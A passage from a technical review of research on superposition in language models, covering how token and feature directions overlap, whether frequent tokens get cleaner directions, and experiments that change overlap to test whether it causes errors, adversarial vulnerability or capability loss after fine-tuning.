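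Real text fits this description only approximately, but the trained networks responded to both conditions. At a width of 200, words formed clear clusters by meaning. At a width of 800 the clusters faded, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a smaller test with twelve artificial months, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles when it had twelve.

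The month names from Wikipedia also form a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. No two of their directions are at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance. Interference from "December" helps the network read "Christmas". If all twelve months appear, their effects nearly cancel.

The word "Beatles" shows how much a reading can depend on context. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely recovered it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and in 81% of the passages containing the word, the reading was better than for the word alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false reading. The same suppression makes a word in an unusual context nearly disappear. Words for which the network explained less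 than 30% of the variance still fell into meaningful clusters, so a sensible position among related words doesn't prove that the network stores a word well.

At a width of 800, a linear decoder recovered at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. This is evidence that frequent words are easier to decode, but not that they overlap less with other words, because the test counts any nonzero overlap as sharing. The 522 could include words with heavy overlap as well as words with almost none.

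Weight decay removed rare features in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, where features were independent, but in those of Prieto and colleagues, where words were correlated, it led the network to use correlated words to help reconstruct one another. Knowing that a language model was trained with weight decay is therefore not enough to predict what happens to its rare tokens.

Prieto and colleagues also found similar clusters of words, and a circle for the days of the week, in text from the wider web. They found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer trained to report which tokens had already appeared. Adding function words to the bags of words would hardly test how a model represents them, because "the" would appear in almost every 20-line sample. A network could reproduce it with a constant bias, without giving it a direction.

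### Sharing without a shortage

Lecomte and colleagues showed that several features can come to share a neuron even when the network has enough capacity for every feature. This is known as incidental polysemanticity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) attributes it to the initial weights, which can place a neuron close to several concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites Lecomte and colleagues' result as evidence that polysemanticity doesn't require a shortage of capacity.

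A simple model shows how chance could lead features to share a neuron. Suppose that each feature ends up on the neuron that responded to it most at the start, and that every neuron is equally likely to be the one. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. With a million neurons, there would still be about a 39% chance that at least one pair shared a neuron.

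If two features come to share a neuron by accident early in training, later training could separate them because they interfere with each other. But gradient descent got stuck in poor arrangements in experiments by Elhage and colleagues, so the pairing may last. A neuron shared by a comma and an unrelated concept is therefore weak evidence that the model had too few neurons to represent them separately. Comparing training runs from different random starting points would help identify accidental pairings, which should change from run to run.

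### Interference in the weights

Overlapping features also affect the connections between layers. Olah and colleagues return to the original toy network and multiply its two steps together to get the table WᵀW. Each entry is the effective weight from one input feature to one output feature. The network's task is to copy every feature, so the diagonal entries are useful and the others should be zero. But with 100 features in 20 dimensions, only 2,000 adjustable numbers determine the 10,000 entries, so the network can't set each one separately. Olah and colleagues call the unwanted entries *interference weights*.

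They offer two ways to define such a weight. One compares the trained weight with the weight that the network would have if it had room for every feature. The other removes the weight and checks whether the loss gets worse. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. (They stopped this training early. In fully trained networks the interference weights had more structure but still did not agree perfectly.)

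In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task than copying, many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so size alone doesn't distinguish them. Olah and colleagues call all of these results very preliminary, comparable to what a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

In a follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found a clear case of interference in a real language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. Its embedding and readout tables contain 2.1 million numbers, but the dot products between their rows give 16.8 million direct connections from an input token to an output token. The strongest connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection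 makes the prediction worse whenever it affects it.

The damage is small because other parts of the model outweigh this connection. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each connection changes the output probabilities, and the one to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most influential connections from "IN". They then rewrote the whole model as 331 million direct connections. Removing the least influential 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) per token. The great majority of the most influential connections were helpful.

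This suggests that token frequency affects interference in a way that the angles between vectors would not reveal. Training does little to correct a bad connection that rarely changes a prediction, but a false boost to the comma would worsen predictions in many more contexts than one to "utions". Interference should therefore collect on connections between tokens where it seldom affects predictions. Turner and colleagues did not sort their results by token frequency, so this remains a guess. They also infer that the lack of dimensions caused the "utions" connection. Training the same model at several widths would test that more directly.

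### The features are the researcher's choice

Small networks are good for establishing causes because researchers can make one feature rarer, or change only the weight decay, and see which feature directions move. They can also check every feature value they read from the network against the true value.

Because the researcher chooses the features in these experiments, a shape that appears in a small network may have a different cause when it appears in a language model. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. The network arranged the numbers in a circle, although none tended to occur together, because it used their sines and cosines to do the addition. Keeping only the directions for those sines and cosines left accuracy at 94%, while removing them reduced it to 3%. A circle alone therefore doesn't show whether it came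 from words that occur together or from a calculation.

Tokens in a language model exclude one another, differ enormously in frequency and compete through a softmax. None of the toy networks had features with all three properties. Elhage and colleagues tested mutually exclusive features with equal frequencies, Liu and colleagues tested independent features with unequal frequencies, and Prieto and colleagues used real words but left out the most common ones. Depending on the setup, a frequent feature got its own dimension, overlapped slightly less with other features, or shared directions with the words around it.

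## Overlap between token vectors in trained models

Token vectors are the easiest feature directions to study in a trained language model. The embedding and readout tables are part of the published weights, so anyone can compute the angle between two token vectors without running the model, although interpreting the angle is harder.

### Cosines between readout rows

Liu and colleagues used these tables to test whether their toy-model results carry over to real models. They treated each token as one feature and its readout row as the feature's direction. The tables came from four open model families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). They scaled each row to length 1, computed the cosine of every pair of rows, and averaged the squared cosines.

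The average fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the width m grew, as it does in the toy networks under strong superposition. Liu and colleagues call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. They concluded that the models are in the strong regime because every token had a readout row of nonzero length, even though there were far more tokens than dimensions. That is a weak test, since a randomly initialized row has a nonzero length even if training never makes it useful.

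They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate L₀ for each pairing of model family and text collection. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1. At 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Published results for Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, give a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

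The wider models in these families are also deeper, so the exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues accept that depth contributes to the loss, but argue that the contributions of depth and width should shrink at a similar rate if developers balance the two well. They may be right, but then an exponent near 1 is weaker evidence about overlap in particular.

A bigger problem is that random vectors would also produce the 1/m trend, because their typical overlap is very close to the Welch floor. The statistic therefore can't distinguish the best possible arrangement from a random one.

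It also reveals little about frequent tokens. Liu and colleagues confirmed that token frequencies fall roughly as 1/rank, but they did not break down the language models' overlaps by frequency. Their average gives every pair of tokens equal weight, and in a vocabulary of 50,000 only 0.4% of pairs include one of the 100 most common tokens. The average would therefore hardly change even if the vectors for those 100 tokens were at right angles to all the others.

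The argument that connects overlap to loss also assumes that tokens can stand in for features, although a model also represents concepts that are not tokens, and a word with several meanings may need several features. It further assumes that the rows spread out evenly. Liu and colleagues start from a hidden state that points exactly along the correct token's readout row, and expand the loss in powers of the overlaps with the other rows. If the directions are evenly spread, positive and negative overlaps cancel in the first-order term, leaving the squared overlaps, which follow the 1/m trend. They concede that the cancellation is imperfect, because "I like" can precede both "cats" and "dogs", which pulls those two rows together. They treat the remainder as a small constant that does not depend on width.

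### Why rows drift together

Training itself gives readout rows a reason to spread unevenly. Let pᵥ be the probability that the model gave to token v, h the final hidden state and η the step size. After one prediction, plain gradient descent changes the rows as follows:

wᵥ ← wᵥ + η(1 − pᵥ)h, if v is the token that came next

wᵥ ← wᵥ − ηpᵥh, for every other token

Each prediction pulls the correct token's row towards the hidden state and pushes all the others away from it. Suppose an untrained model gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. Over a million predictions, a token that comes up once receives one pull of size 1 and pushes that add up to 20. A comma that makes up 5% of the text receives pulls that add up to 50,000 and pushes that add up to 19. If the hidden states share a direction, the rows of rare tokens all move away from it.

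He, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe this drift in *Learning to Read Out* and credit the observation to Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). In their own study of how the readout changes during training, they subtract the mean row at each checkpoint so that its growth doesn't affect the results. The equations give the direction of each push, but not how far rare tokens have drifted in any particular trained model.

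The drift limits itself because the model gives a rare token less probability as the token's row moves away, which weakens the pushes. The pushes and pulls balance on average once the model predicts the token about as often as it occurs.

Under plain gradient descent, the pushes and pulls from each prediction sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the mean row would not move. Most developers instead use Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. Small pushes on rare tokens can then move their rows nearly as far as large pulls move the rows of frequent tokens, and the mean row can drift.

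### What a cosine means after centring

A component that all readout rows share has no effect on the model's predictions. Adding the same vector c to every row adds the same number, ⟨c, h⟩, to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A large enough c would therefore bring the cosine between every pair of rows close to 1 without changing any probability.

Even a modest shared component raises the mean squared cosine between rows, the statistic that Liu and colleagues used. If 10% of each row's squared length lies along one common direction and the rest is random, the mean squared cosine at a width of 768 is 0.011 instead of 0.0013, and widening the model to 4,096 dimensions lowers it by only 8%. Liu and colleagues describe scaling the rows to length 1 but not subtracting a mean, so differences in the shared component could explain some of the noise in their data.

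The usual remedy is centring, or subtracting the mean row from every row before computing cosines. A centred cosine compares how two tokens' logits depart from the average logit. If it is positive, hidden states that raise one token's logit above the average tend to raise the other's too. Centring is harder to justify for embedding rows, because a vector added to all of them passes through every layer and can change the output.

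Centring doesn't remove a component that frequent tokens share only with one another. Suppose 1% of tokens are frequent and lie 10 units away from the rare tokens along some direction. The mean is close to the rare tokens, so after centring the frequent tokens are at 9.9 and the rare ones at −0.1. Frequent tokens would then have high cosines with each other just because they are all frequent. A fair comparison of overlap between frequent and rare tokens would have to remove this direction too.

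### A direction for token frequency

There is good reason to expect such a direction. A comma that makes up 5% of the text is 50,000 times as common as a token that occurs once in a million, so when the context doesn't help, its logit should be about 10.8 higher. Many models have no separate output bias for each token, but they can still produce this gap if hidden states share a component and the readout rows of frequent tokens extend further along it. Gradient updates during training move the rows towards this arrangement.

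In many open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, linear regression finds a direction in the token vectors that tracks token frequency. A weighted sum of a vector's coordinates typically correlates at about 0.9 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, in both embedding and readout tables. Most of these correlations use counts from a public text collection because the real training data are not available. In two small models trained on Shakespeare, where the exact counts are known, the fit was at least as good. Adding the direction to GPT-2's final hidden state shifts its output towards more common or rarer tokens, but only when the added vector is very large. Frequency is therefore easy to read from the vectors, but these results are weak evidence that the model relies on that direction to make predictions.

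Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, looked for the part of the readout table that most affects the logits of frequent tokens. They used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions in hidden-state space, ranked by how much a step along each one changes the logits overall. They then calculated the hidden state whose logits come closest to the log frequencies of all tokens, removed one direction at a time from it, and recorded how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed.

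The directions with the strongest and the weakest overall effect on the logits caused the largest changes. The pattern was the same in Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Rare tokens and randomly chosen ones were much less sensitive to these directions.

The calculated hidden state can have large components along directions at the weak end of the ranking, because changing the logits even slightly along these directions takes a large component. Real hidden states may not have such large components. However, Wu and colleagues also removed both ends of the ranking from real text embeddings, vectors that summarise a passage for tasks such as search. This improved the embeddings by up to 14.1% on a standard benchmark, which suggests that these directions matter in practice too.

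Their measure may exaggerate the difference between frequent and rare tokens, because it divides the change in the logits by the size of the logits. In this calculation the logits are close to log frequencies, about −5 for a token that makes up 1% of text and −14 for one that occurs once in a million. The same change would therefore look about three times as large for the frequent token.

The finding is evidence that frequent tokens, as a group, depend on a particular part of the readout table, but not that each token has its own direction. A hundred tokens could depend on the same few directions and still interfere with one another.

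### Splitting readout rows into shared parts

A cosine reduces the relation between two rows to one number. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, instead rewrite each row as a sum of directions that many tokens can share:

wᵥ = μ + Σᵢ zᵥᵢdᵢ + rᵥ

Here μ is the mean row, the dᵢ are the shared directions, zᵥᵢ is the amount of direction i in token v's row, and rᵥ is the part of that row the sum leaves out.

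To find the directions, they subtract the mean, scale each row to length 1 and train a sparse autoencoder on the rows rather than on hidden states. In the main experiments, the autoencoder can use at most 256 directions per row, out of a set up to 32 times as large as the model's width. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt rows and in the logit of the model's top-ranked token on English text. Half of the training rows are drawn evenly from the vocabulary, and the other half are weighted towards tokens that often appear among the model's top predictions.

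Taking the dot product of a hidden state with each part of a row splits the token's logit into contributions that add up exactly. To test how much the rebuilt rows preserve, He and colleagues put them in place of the original readout table and checked whether the same token still came first. These are some of their results with the largest set of directions:

| Model | Variance of the rows explained | Same top token |
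|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 89% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 85% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 83% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 83% | 33% |

The two Gemma models have nearly the same explained variance but very different agreement on the top token. This agreement depends on whether the part of a row that the rebuilt version misses lines up with the hidden states the model produces. On 8,009 differences between pairs of logits, pooled over six models, the rebuilt rows gave the right token the higher logit 93% of the time, with a median error of 10%. A method that rebuilt each difference from the 128 nearest rows did so 86% of the time, with a median error of 29%.

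Explained variance can be high even if tokens don't share directions. Ministral's largest set contains 131,072 directions, as many as the model has tokens, so each token could have its own direction and the table could be rebuilt perfectly. Which tokens use the same direction is better evidence of sharing.

One example is "London" and its Chinese equivalent, "伦敦". He et al. gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt that asked for the capital of the UK, then decoded an intermediate hidden state with two translation maps, which are learned functions that convert an intermediate state into a form the readout table can score. The map fitted on English text ranked "London" first, and the one fitted on Chinese text ranked "伦敦" first. The same shared direction contributed most to both scores.

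A single row can also combine several features. The token "bug" has one readout row, but insect-related directions contributed more to its score in a passage about insects, and software-related directions contributed more in one about programming. For 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B, He and colleagues chose eight directions for each meaning and used their total contribution to identify the meaning in new passages. The method was correct 90% of the time, averaged equally over meanings, compared with 41% when they chose the directions using shuffled labels.

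These results weaken the case for treating each token as one feature. Overlap between the rows for "London" and "伦敦" is useful because both are answers to the same question, but it raises the squared cosine just as accidental interference does.

The individual directions are less certain than the groups of tokens that share them. When He and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from new random starting points, a third run recovered 72–75% of the related tokens on which two earlier runs had agreed, while looking up neighbouring rows recovered 43–49%. The researchers did not compare frequent tokens with rare ones because they had no token counts that matched the rows.

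### Word pairs: early evidence from neurons

"Social security" has no row in either table because it consists of two tokens. If a model represents the phrase as a unit, one of its layers has to build the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that the summed activity of three polysemantic neurons picked out "social security", which is early evidence that models represent such phrases with overlapping features.

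Researchers tested 21 word pairs whose meaning changes when the two words appear together. For each pair, they looked for neurons in Pythia's MLP layers that responded to the pair but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. One responded to "prime factors", but across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

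Gurnee and colleagues also found a clue in the weights. An idealised design for packing many word pairs into a few neurons requires large input weights and strongly negative biases. They found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers, where they expect a model to join tokens into words and phrases.

A group of neurons can detect a feature better than a single neuron without any superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model that could identify a living female soccer player by combining one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "soccer". This kind of combination is a less natural explanation for how neurons detect "social security", because the neurons involved also respond to seemingly unrelated phrases.

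The evidence comes from neurons, not token vectors, in models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Since then, many researchers have turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders. The experiment on "bug" and other ambiguous words similarly adds up several components to identify one meaning. But later work has shown that networks with random weights can look surprisingly similar to trained ones.

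### Controls with random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated this on copies with random weights, including one that kept the trained token tables and one from before the first training step. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent vector.

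To score each recovered feature automatically, a language model wrote a short description of what activated it, then tried to use that description to tell real activations from false ones. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model, while the control with inconsistent vectors scored near chance. For the smallest models, features from the random copies scored worse than those from the trained models.

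A sparse autoencoder can find a clean "comma" feature even in a random network, probably because the network still receives the same vector each time a comma appears. Heap and colleagues also counted how many different tokens activated each feature, and found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models but remained specific to one or a few in the random copies. Finding a single-token feature is therefore weak evidence that training gave the token special treatment.

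The same team asked whether word vectors themselves show signs of superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on GloVe vectors, which an older method computes from how often words appear near each other, and on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance. If the vectors are sums of a few shared directions, an autoencoder should rebuild them accurately while using few directions at a time. On artificial data built this way, it did far better than on the Gaussian control. On GloVe vectors its advantage was smaller. (They ran the same test on Pythia's embedding tables, but their main text describes the result only for GloVe.)

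Passing the vectors through an untrained two-layer network made both the GloVe vectors and the Gaussian ones easier to rebuild from a few directions. Part of the explanation is simple. If a hidden state is a sum of feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix A gives

Ah = Σᵢ fᵢ(Awᵢ)

which has the same features along new directions. So a random linear layer preserves any superposition that was already in its input. The ReLU may account for the improvement in the Gaussian vectors, because it turns many neurons off. The output is then a sum of contributions from the remaining neurons, which looks like a sparse sum of features even though the network has learned none.

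Heap and colleagues use controls that mainly weaken evidence based on the amount of overlap or on how well a set of directions reconstructs the data, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. Random readout rows would also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m, but there would be no reason for "London" and "伦敦" to share a direction.

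## Does overlap cause errors? Experiments that change it

The cosine between two feature directions measures how much they overlap, but the overlap may be harmless or even useful. To show harm, researchers have to change the overlap and see whether the model's errors change too. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by a similar standard, reserving the highest grades for work that intervenes on a feature and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

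An ideal experiment would compare two versions of a language model that have the same features and abilities but differ in how much their feature directions overlap. The researcher would switch the same feature on or off in both and measure the side effects on other features and on the output. Smaller side effects in the version with less overlap would show that overlap was causing them. However, most ways of reducing overlap also change which features the model represents.

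### Almost orthogonal features

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, come closest to this design. They inserted an SAE after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The SAE has 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions and keeps only the 20 most active features at each position. Later layers receive only the hidden state that the SAE rebuilds, so the SAE's directions are the actual feature directions at this point in the model.

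They trained the SAE to minimise

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩², with the sum over all pairs i < j

where x is the hidden state, x̂ is the rebuilt version and the dᵢ are the SAE's directions. The penalty λ therefore acts on overlaps within the SAE, not directly on the model's original weights. To save computation, each training step penalised only the overlaps among 1,024 randomly chosen directions. The researchers then froze the directions and fine-tuned the model around them on maths problems. They did this for four values of λ. Larger values reduced the overlap, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, stayed about the same.

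No penalty could remove the overlap completely. At best, training can spread the interference thinly across the directions. If the directions have length 1, the Welch bound puts their typical cosine at 0.02 or more. That is small, but the squared cosines between one direction and all the others add up to at least 27 on average.

For the intervention, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that each stood for a male first name. Whenever one became active in a maths problem, they set it to zero and set another name's feature to 200. With 30 problems and every ordered pair of names, this gave 3,960 examples. The new name appeared in the output 74.9% of the time with a penalty of λ = 10⁻⁴, compared with 62.2% without one. This shows better control over the intended feature, but it doesn't measure side effects on the others.

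Two other measures come closer to that. *ROUGE-L recall* compares the output before and after the swap. It is the length of the longest series of tokens that occurs in both outputs in the same order (gaps allowed), divided by the number of tokens in the original output. If "Mike writes six pages" becomes "Jason writes six pages", three of the four words stay the same, so the score is 0.75.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares how often each SAE feature was used in the two outputs. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

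JSD = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

It is zero when both outputs use the features in the same proportions. Less interference should mean a higher ROUGE-L recall and a lower JSD. Miller and colleagues also ran the test on five animals and five locations, and reported these means and confidence intervals:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁶ | λ = 10⁻⁵ | λ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, ROUGE-L | 0.763 [0.756, 0.771] | 0.746 [0.739, 0.750] | 0.730 [0.723, 0.735] | 0.773 [0.766, 0.779] |
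| Names, JSD | 0.222 [0.219, 0.225] | 0.254 [0.252, 0.257] | 0.235 [0.232, 0.239] | 0.214 [0.211, 0.217] |
| Animals, ROUGE-L | 0.761 [0.741, 0.774] | 0.793 [0.780, 0.804] | 0.797 [0.785, 0.809] | 0.819 [0.803, 0.835] |
| Animals, JSD | 0.259 [0.248, 0.272] | 0.243 [0.233, 0.252] | 0.229 [0.220, 0.241] | 0.246 [0.234, 0.259] |
| Locations, ROUGE-L | 0.898 [0.879, 0.914] | 0.894 [0.867, 0.923] | 0.871 [0.843, 0.893] | 0.894 [0.879, 0.905] |
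| Locations, JSD | 0.236 [0.202, 0.269] | 0.246 [0.214, 0.276] | 0.251 [0.220, 0.278] | 0.182 [0.167, 0.198] |

Compared with no penalty, the strictest penalty gives a lower JSD for names and locations, and the intervals don't overlap, though for names they miss each other by only 0.002. For animals they do overlap. ROUGE-L recall improves clearly only for animals. For names the intervals overlap slightly, which leaves the difference borderline, and for locations there is no improvement at all. (The text of the paper credits the ROUGE-L improvement to locations and claims a lower JSD on every dataset, which doesn't match its tables.)

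The two middle penalties are a bigger problem for the interference explanation because, for names, both did worse than no penalty on both measures, with clearly separate intervals. Going from no penalty to a penalty of 10⁻⁶ raised the JSD by 0.032, four times as much as the strictest penalty lowered it. Miller and colleagues trained only one SAE per penalty, so differences of this size could come from variation between training runs, which the intervals don't cover.

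The model with the strictest penalty also used only about two thirds as many features as the one without a penalty, which could lower the JSD by itself. The penalty applies to dot products rather than cosines, so training could also reduce the penalty by shortening the directions, unless their lengths are held fixed.

For animals, the model with the strictest penalty was more accurate after the swap, 72.5% against 62.8%. This was probably because it was better at these 16 problems, not because the swap had fewer side effects. Side effects should grow with the size of the intervention, but the difference in accuracy was larger, 78.4% against 60.0%, when the researchers set the new feature to 10 instead of 200.

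Control also improved when the experiment was repeated in Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta. With stricter penalties, new names appeared more often, and under the two strictest penalties the old names disappeared more reliably. There is therefore fairly good evidence that less overlap makes a feature easier to swap, but much weaker evidence that it reduces side effects. One reason the second is weaker, which Miller and colleagues acknowledge, is that a person's name has no bearing on the answer to a maths problem.

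### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network give the wrong answer, although a person would still give the right one. Interference could explain why such changes exist. An attacker can alter many features slightly, choosing the changes so that all the resulting interference pushes a reading in the same direction. With 50,000 evenly spread directions in 768 dimensions, a change of a given total size can shift the difference between two readings about eight times as far as it could if the directions were perpendicular.

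Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but they were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a stronger attack on networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They increased superposition by making features rarer, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend rather than created it.

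They also ran the experiment in reverse by training networks on attacked inputs, which is called adversarial training. These networks had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the adversarially trained one.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training makes toy networks of the same size drop features. In the clearest experiment, 30 features had values of up to 6 and the other 70 had values of at most 0.2. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 features with small values.

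This result was close to guaranteed. The attack could change an input by 10% of the average input's size, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value of a weak feature. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so the network had little to gain from keeping it. Elimadi found a similar but less tidy effect when all features had the same strength, at four sparsity levels chosen from the range where the effect appears. In both cases, adversarial training reduces overlap by removing features, so it fails the requirement that everything else stay fixed.

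Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled overlap by making networks sort their inputs into classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class a to class b. In a linear network, the most effective attack changes each input feature i in proportion to

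⟨vᵢ, w_b − w_a⟩

where vᵢ is the feature's direction in the narrow layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. If all directions are perpendicular, only inputs belonging to a or b change. When they overlap, the attack also uses inputs that have nothing to do with either class.

A standard search method found attacks that had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. This match is only weak evidence about overlap, because the method follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula gives the gradient of the difference between the two scores whether or not directions overlap. The results on transfer are more informative. As the feature arrangements of separately trained networks became more similar, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98%.

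Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers, including some without an added narrow layer. But narrowing a layer also limits how much information it can carry, so any loss of robustness could have more than one cause. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real model, so in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could vary only robustness. SAEs rebuilt the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild however much the features overlap.

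It's unclear how much of this carries over to language models. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly, but text consists of whole tokens, so an attacker can't change thousands of features by tiny amounts through the prompt. Miller and colleagues suggest testing whether more orthogonal features also make a model more robust.

### Loss of abilities after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task often makes it worse at other tasks. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, attribute this to interference. They argue that any two features are rarely active together in the varied text of pretraining, so the model keeps their directions nearly perpendicular. In narrow fine-tuning data, the features relevant to the task are active together most of the time, so the model merges them to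 save room.

Suppose two features with perpendicular directions a and b merge into the single direction (a + b)/√2. When ordinary text activates only the first feature, the model can represent it only along the merged direction, which gives ½a + ½b. The reading for the first feature is then half its true value, and the reading for the second is 0.5 when it should be 0. Later layers pass this error on, and it may raise the logit of a wrong token above that of the right one.

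Toy networks do merge features in this way when the features always occur together and capacity is limited. Applying the theory to a language model requires further assumptions. Chen and colleagues suppose that each feature has its own row in an idealised, "virtual" weight matrix, so that changing one row moves one feature, whereas real rows serve many features. The merging must also happen during fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining.

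They tested this with a new training method, AEGIS, which adds a term to the usual loss. On a set of general text, this term penalises large changes in the gap between the correct token's logit and each competitor's, as well as any competitor that overtakes the correct token. They compared AEGIS with ordinary fine-tuning on the same task plus general text. After tuning on GSM8K, models trained with AEGIS had higher average scores on 44 other benchmarks: 0.429 versus 0.391 for Mistral-7B, 0.683 versus 0.668 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.584 versus 0.553 for Gemma-2-9B.

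AEGIS thus seems to help, but that is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. Chen and colleagues also counted new reversals in Qwen2.5-7B, cases where a competitor overtook the correct token only after fine-tuning. For GSM8K, AEGIS reduced them from 2.32 million to 1.55 million. But AEGIS penalises such reversals directly, so it should reduce them whatever their cause.

The counts are also hard to reconcile. The original model ranked a competitor above the correct token in 18.57 million cases. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K added 2.32 million such cases and fixed 5.75 million, which should leave about 15.1 million, but the reported total is 4.37 million.

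The main rival explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model's output probabilities towards the new data, and this shift carries over to other text. Chen and colleagues consider this too coarse because it doesn't identify what goes wrong inside the model. But both explanations predict that holding logits near their old values on general text will preserve abilities. Their main experiments measured logits and accuracy, which can't distinguish between the two explanations.

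A better test would follow individual features through fine-tuning, check whether features that were active together had merged, and then separate any that had to see whether the lost abilities returned. Chen and colleagues also expect rare tokens to suffer most, because a rare token often leads by only a small margin when it is the correct one. Sorting the new reversals by token frequency would be an easy first check.

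### Harm traced in language models

Researchers have traced very little harm in full-size language models to interference. Of these experiments, only those of Miller and colleagues changed the overlap between features in a language model, and they measured the effects of manually swapping features rather than errors on ordinary text. The clearest single case of interference is still the connection from "IN" to "utions" in a one-layer model, which did almost no damage. Researchers also remove single-token features from larger models, but this shows what a feature contributes, not how much harm its overlap with other features causes.

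No experiment of this kind has tested whether frequent tokens, such as the comma or "the", cause or suffer less interference than rare ones. Miller and colleagues swapped names, animals and locations, and neither they nor Chen and colleagues reported results by token frequency.

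## Sparse autoencoder features: are frequent tokens less pure?

Researchers can also use the features that SAEs recover from a language model to compare frequent and rare tokens. They can find the token that activates each feature most and check how often other tokens activate it too. Theory predicts cleaner directions for frequent features, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also argues, so other tokens should rarely activate the features of frequent tokens. But in the largest study of such features, most single-word features represent words of medium frequency.

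### Gap ratio and lexical purity

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, call a feature *single-token* if one vocabulary item and its variants dominate its activation. To find such features, they take the 20 slots in a feature's list of top activating tokens and compute two numbers. If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations in the list, the *gap ratio* is

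gap = (v₁ − v₂)/v₁

*Lexical purity* is the share of the 20 slots that hold the same word, ignoring capitals and leading spaces. (The version used on activations also merges inflected forms, so "follows" and "following" count as one word.) A feature needs a gap of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6. Here are two invented features:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 slots | 13 "the" or "The", 7 other words | 9 "of", 6 "in", 5 "for" |
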